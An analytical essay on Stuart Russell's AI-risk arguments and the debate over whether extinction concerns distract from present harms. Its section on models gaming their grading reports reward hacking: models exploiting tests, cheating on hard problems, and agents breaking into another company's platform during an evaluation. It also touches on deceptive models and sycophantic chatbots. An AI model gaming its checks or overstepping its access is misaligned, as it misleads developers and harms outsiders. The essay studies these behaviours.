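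Richards and colleagues considered whether a machine might manipulate people into building or deploying things for it. They thought the best defence was to deal with the manipulation that already happens, much as companies train staff to recognize fraudulent emails. Part of Russell's July testimony works as a reply. He said that an AI system does not need a body to have an enormous effect, because it can send email, buy goods and services online and hire people.

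Their objection is stronger against the risk of extinction than against the risk of losing control. A machine that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily to let them switch it off. Checkpoints also work only if people recognize them in time and agree to stop. A system capable of deception could make that harder, and so could companies that profit from each new step in automation.

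### Models that game their grading

When Russell made his argument to the Senate, there was little direct evidence about how capable, general-purpose models would pursue a flawed objective. Since then, developers have made much more use of training that rewards a model for completing a task, such as writing software that passes a set of tests. This brings language models closer to the King Midas case, because people again specify what the machine should achieve.

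Models often find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, a problem called reward hacking. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) includes cases from 2025 in which METR, which evaluates AI models, found models exploiting the tests or timers that determined their scores.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models did this. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without R1-Zero's additional reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. That suggests the extra training encouraged the behaviour, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

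*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five newer models. Most cheated more often as the task became harder, and instructions to follow the rules reduced the cheating but did not end it. When the models could remember earlier games, those that had started cheating tended to continue.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen problems and made sure they could not get the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's platform during an evaluation, apparently to learn how it was scored.

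These results support Russell's claim that capable systems may pursue the measure they were given at the expense of what people intended. How strongly they support his prediction about control depends partly on why this happens. Gui considers the behaviour a shortcut that models learn in training environments that leak the answer, and not a sign of intelligence. If Gui is right, developers might remove much of it by repairing those environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* argues instead that the behaviour is a structural result of capable models optimizing an imperfect measure, and that changes to training may not be enough. The two Claude models with a rate of 0% show that it can be avoided on at least one benchmark.

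Gaming a test also falls far short of preventing humans from switching a system off, and none of these benchmarks measured whether a system would do that. The agents that broke into another company's platform came closer to what Russell predicted, because they went beyond their task and acted against outsiders. Still, reward hacking is a better early example of the fault Russell describes than recommender systems are, because the developers want working software and get something else, so the machine isn't simply doing what its owner wants. But it most directly harms developers and their customers, whereas the critics of 2023 worried more about job applicants and people under surveillance.

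| Harm | Cause Russell gives | How well the shared cause fits |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Polluted or unrepresentative data and misunderstanding of the social setting; for photo labels, equal costs for all errors | Partly: well for badly chosen error costs, poorly for biased records and unjust uses |
| False and racist chatbot output | Training for plausible rather than beneficial text; no coherent model of the world | Well, apart from errors that come from confusion or ignorance |
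| Deepfakes and influence campaigns | People who use AI to deceive | Poorly, because this is misuse |
| Job losses | AI systems that outperform people | Poorly |
| Loss of control | Wrongly specified or unknown objectives in highly capable systems; deliberate deployment of unsafe AI | Well for wrongly specified objectives, loosely for unknown ones, poorly for deliberate deployment |

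## Do the two concerns compete?

Two problems can have the same cause and still compete for time in a hearing, grant money or space in a bill. Whether concern about extinction takes attention or resources away from addressing present harms is a factual question, and the answer may differ for the public, for institutions and for the law.

### What headlines about extinction do to readers

The best evidence about individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments on 10,800 different people between February and June 2024. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

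The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

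| Effect of reading extinction headlines on | Studies 1 and 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant (Study 2) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline (Study 2) | +0.11, not significant |

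Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, a few will look significant by chance, so significance here is adjusted for the number of tests.

Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the third study, which used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was not significant after correction. Ratings of present harms mostly rose slightly or did not change. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

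The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms, which is the effect distraction would have. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third study was larger, asked participants to rate every statement rather than one chosen at random, and found no drop. Chance is therefore the more likely explanation, but the third study had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect limited to Britain.

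*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary, goes too far in taking the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Participants thought about biased decisions because the researchers asked about them, whereas the critics worry about what happens when nobody asks. Participants could also rate every problem highly, but a committee with limited time has to leave something out. The control group read nothing, while in a newspaper an article about extinction may replace one about bias. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with the year of coverage that all the participants had lived through. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

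Extinction risk may also draw less public attention away from present harms than the critics feared. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI more readily.

### Laws, grants and summits

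Members of the public don't set budgets or write laws. The most detailed look at the institutions that do is a late 2023 post on an online forum where many participants consider extinction risk a top priority. Its writer works in AI governance and is closer to their view than to the critics'. The writer looked at laws, Google searches, social media followers and grants, and considered each kind of evidence weak by itself.

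President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. Well-known critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast during the extinction debate as before it. In a statistical model of search data, more interest in extinction risk was associated with less interest in copyright and more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For ten of the fourteen topics tested, the estimate was compatible with no effect.

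Grant figures are more concrete. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the annual rate almost quadrupled. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how long. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities from before the debate.

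All these figures are hard to interpret because ChatGPT's release increased interest in almost everything to do with AI. Work on present harms could have grown and still be less than it would have been without talk of extinction. Suppose a committee held 10 hearings on AI one year, 8 of them about present harms, and 30 the next year, 18 of them about present harms. Hearings on present harms more than doubled, but their share fell from 80% to 60%. If ChatGPT alone would have led to 30 hearings with the same 80% share, 24 would have been about present harms, so talk of extinction displaced 6. If the committee held the extra 20 only because extinction alarmed its members, talk of extinction added 10 hearings on present harms. No one has data that would distinguish these two cases.

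The clearest sign that extinction risk crowds out present harms is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought that existing international processes and national governments could handle these better.

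That is a sensible division of labour if those other processes get comparable political attention, but a summit hosted by a prime minister is hard to match. Not all researchers worried about loss of control had asked for the narrow agenda. About a week earlier, Russell and other researchers had published a paper that treated social harms, malicious use and loss of control together (summarised in CHAI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, 2023).

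The US Senate also devoted a forum to extinction risk on 6 December 2023, to which Russell submitted his last statement of the year. Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, raised the distraction objection at the same forum. She argued in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) that doomsday scenarios "should not distract Congress" from harms that Americans already suffer, such as racially biased medical treatment and arbitrary decisions about benefits.

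Haven did not want Congress to ignore extreme risks. She thought that laws requiring testing, evaluation and reporting would deal with present harms and reveal new dangers as they appeared. For example, researchers had learned that AI could help devise new poisons because they could test it. She added that the option of not using an unsafe system matters both to people who worry about extinction and to people denied housing by an algorithm. Most of this is compatible with Russell's proposals, but she disagreed with him about where to start and doubted that better alignment would help when a system's purpose is unjust.

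Haven argued for starting with the present partly because lawmakers who tried to prevent nuclear war knew what nuclear weapons did, while there was no comparable evidence about AI. She treated a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure as a thought experiment. The agents that broke into another company's platform in 2026 did not attack critical infrastructure, but they make that scenario much less hypothetical than when she wrote.

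According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords said that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

### The objection since 2025

Critics still raise the objection. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that talk of superintelligence diverts policy attention and funding, lets the largest firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid a later disaster. He classes job losses, bias and concentrated power as observable risks, and the misalignment of superintelligent machines as speculative.

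El Louadi doesn't measure how much attention or money is diverted. He argues instead that extinction risk is too speculative to deserve either, and much of his evidence for that is out of date. For example, he cites shrinking yearly gains on the MMLU benchmark as a sign of diminishing returns, but models were already close to the maximum score. His point about the largest firms is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the pace of progress.

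The most systematic reply comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The philosophers reconstruct the objection as two premises:

1. Talk of extinction risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
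2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, and they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer debate towards the future. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

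This works well against the suspicion that talk of extinction is a public relations strategy. It works less well against the simpler argument by Richards and colleagues that attention is finite and people take cues from one another, because none of the four effects describes that process. Talk of extinction could crowd out other subjects even if it attracted no investment and no executive ever mentioned it. Swoboda and colleagues address this possibility only when discussing the second premise, where they reply that attention is "not always zero-sum". Their main support for that is the review from late 2023, in which it is hard to separate the effect of extinction talk from the effect of ChatGPT.

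The philosophers also tend to treat a lack of evidence for distraction as a reason to doubt it. Laws against deepfakes show that legislators did not forget present harms, but they don't show how many more such laws would have passed without the talk of extinction. The philosophers do concede that this talk could cause "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data first, while someone worried about loss of control might consider that ineffective.

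### Russell's proposals as a test

The July 2023 testimony is a good place to look for such conflicts because Russell tried to address both concerns in one programme. His proposals divide roughly as follows, although he grouped them differently, putting licensing, for instance, under urgent regulation for current problems.

| Main target | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Present harms | Labels for machine-generated content; a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine; precise definitions of fairness and representative data; researchers' access to platform data |
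| Loss of control | Bans on systems that copy themselves or break into other computers; a way to shut down a system and all its copies; hardware that runs only software proved safe |
| Both | Licensing of providers and registration of systems; proof of safety before release; removal from the market for unacceptable behaviour; a new regulatory agency |

The last row is the best evidence that one law can serve both purposes. Russell wanted regulators to withdraw any system that copied itself or defamed a real person. Once a legislature has created the power to remove products, it can forbid another behaviour by adding a single line to the law. He also thought licensing need not be burdensome, and pointed out that about 50,000 new restaurants open in America every year even though each needs about ten permits.

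A strict rule about a present harm could even do more to prevent loss of control than a rule written for that purpose. In his December statement, Russell asked developers to prove before release that a system would not defame real people. No chatbot developer could have proved that in 2023, when ChatGPT was accusing real people of invented crimes. If regulators had enforced the rule literally, they would have kept every large language model off the market until somebody understood how to control one. A legislature would more likely have asked for reasonable precautions. Developers could then have filtered out sentences about named people and learned little about control.

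The choices become harder when a legislature decides which systems need a licence. Russell suggested registering hardware, software and possibly large training runs. A threshold based on the size of the training run would cover the most capable models but not a small program that rejects job applicants. A threshold based on use, such as hiring or lending, would cover that program but might not cover a powerful model that its developer was still testing in private. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Newsom objected that the bill he vetoed concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might do as much damage. A law can use both thresholds, but then the regulator has more systems to inspect with the same staff.

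The two concerns also conflict over open-source models. In December Russell proposed that every copy should register itself and contain code that would let a regulator shut it down. That might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it would burden outsiders who use open models to look for bias or to avoid depending on a large company.

Experts' time would also be scarce. Russell admitted that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit "just those systems that present an existential risk". He also wanted precise definitions of fairness, possibly a different one for each sector. Both tasks need people who understand AI and can draft rules, and he favoured a new agency partly because the federal government had too few such people.

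Russell's requests for research money were less balanced than his legal proposals. He named four lines of research for governments to support: machines that learn human preferences, systems confined to provably sound reasoning, AI built from well-understood components, and mathematical proof that software is correct. All four aim at AI that is safe by design. The first might lead to better recommender systems, but none deals directly with biased records or the social setting in which people use AI, which he had blamed for most bias, so a funding agency that followed this list would be choosing between the two concerns.

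### What Russell has stressed since 2025

Russell has since put more weight on loss of control and on the race between companies. Jin (2025) reported in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* that Russell urged developers to put safety ahead of competition at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Koch writes in *Germansplaining* that Russell gave a talk in Munich titled "How Not to Destroy the World with AI".

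At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Russell told the news agency AFP that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Forster (2026) reported the interview in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Forster, not Russell, mentions job losses, surveillance and online abuse just before Russell's warning about loss of control, but Russell did raise some present harms himself. He said developers were creating "human imitators" whose natural use was to replace people, that India's back-office jobs were ripe for this, and that young people were resisting a technology that took over their thinking.

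Bove's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, drew on the same interview. It included Russell's remarks on Russian roulette, the arms race and extinction, but left out those on jobs and young people. One article proves little, but it shows how news coverage of extinction can displace coverage of present harms even when the speaker raises both.

The magazine Air Mail introduced its August 2026 article on Russell with almost the opposite worry, that other fears had crowded out the fear of AI. It wondered why so few people had listened to his earlier warnings, and suggested that, with so much impending doom, they "couldn't make mental space for one more threat".

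By the autumn, misalignment was a practical problem for a product about to go on sale. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that OpenAI had scrapped a model planned as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported that in the same interview he called perfect alignment unattainable and returned to the King Midas problem.

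In November 2026 Russell spoke to the Estonian broadcaster ERR, in an interview summarised in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He first warned that people could strip the safeguards from freely available models and use them to make biological weapons. He also discussed a shutdown code that a dangerous model could not disable, the use of algorithms in justice systems, and children who lose mental abilities by handing their thinking to AI.

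Russell therefore still discusses present harms, but his examples have changed. Neither the AFP interview nor Daily Baltic's summary mentions recommender systems, his main example in 2023. In the ERR interview, his main example was chatbots. He said developers train them to please users, so they may tell people what they want to hear even when it is false. His remedy was a machine that remains uncertain about its goals, which is also his remedy for loss of control.
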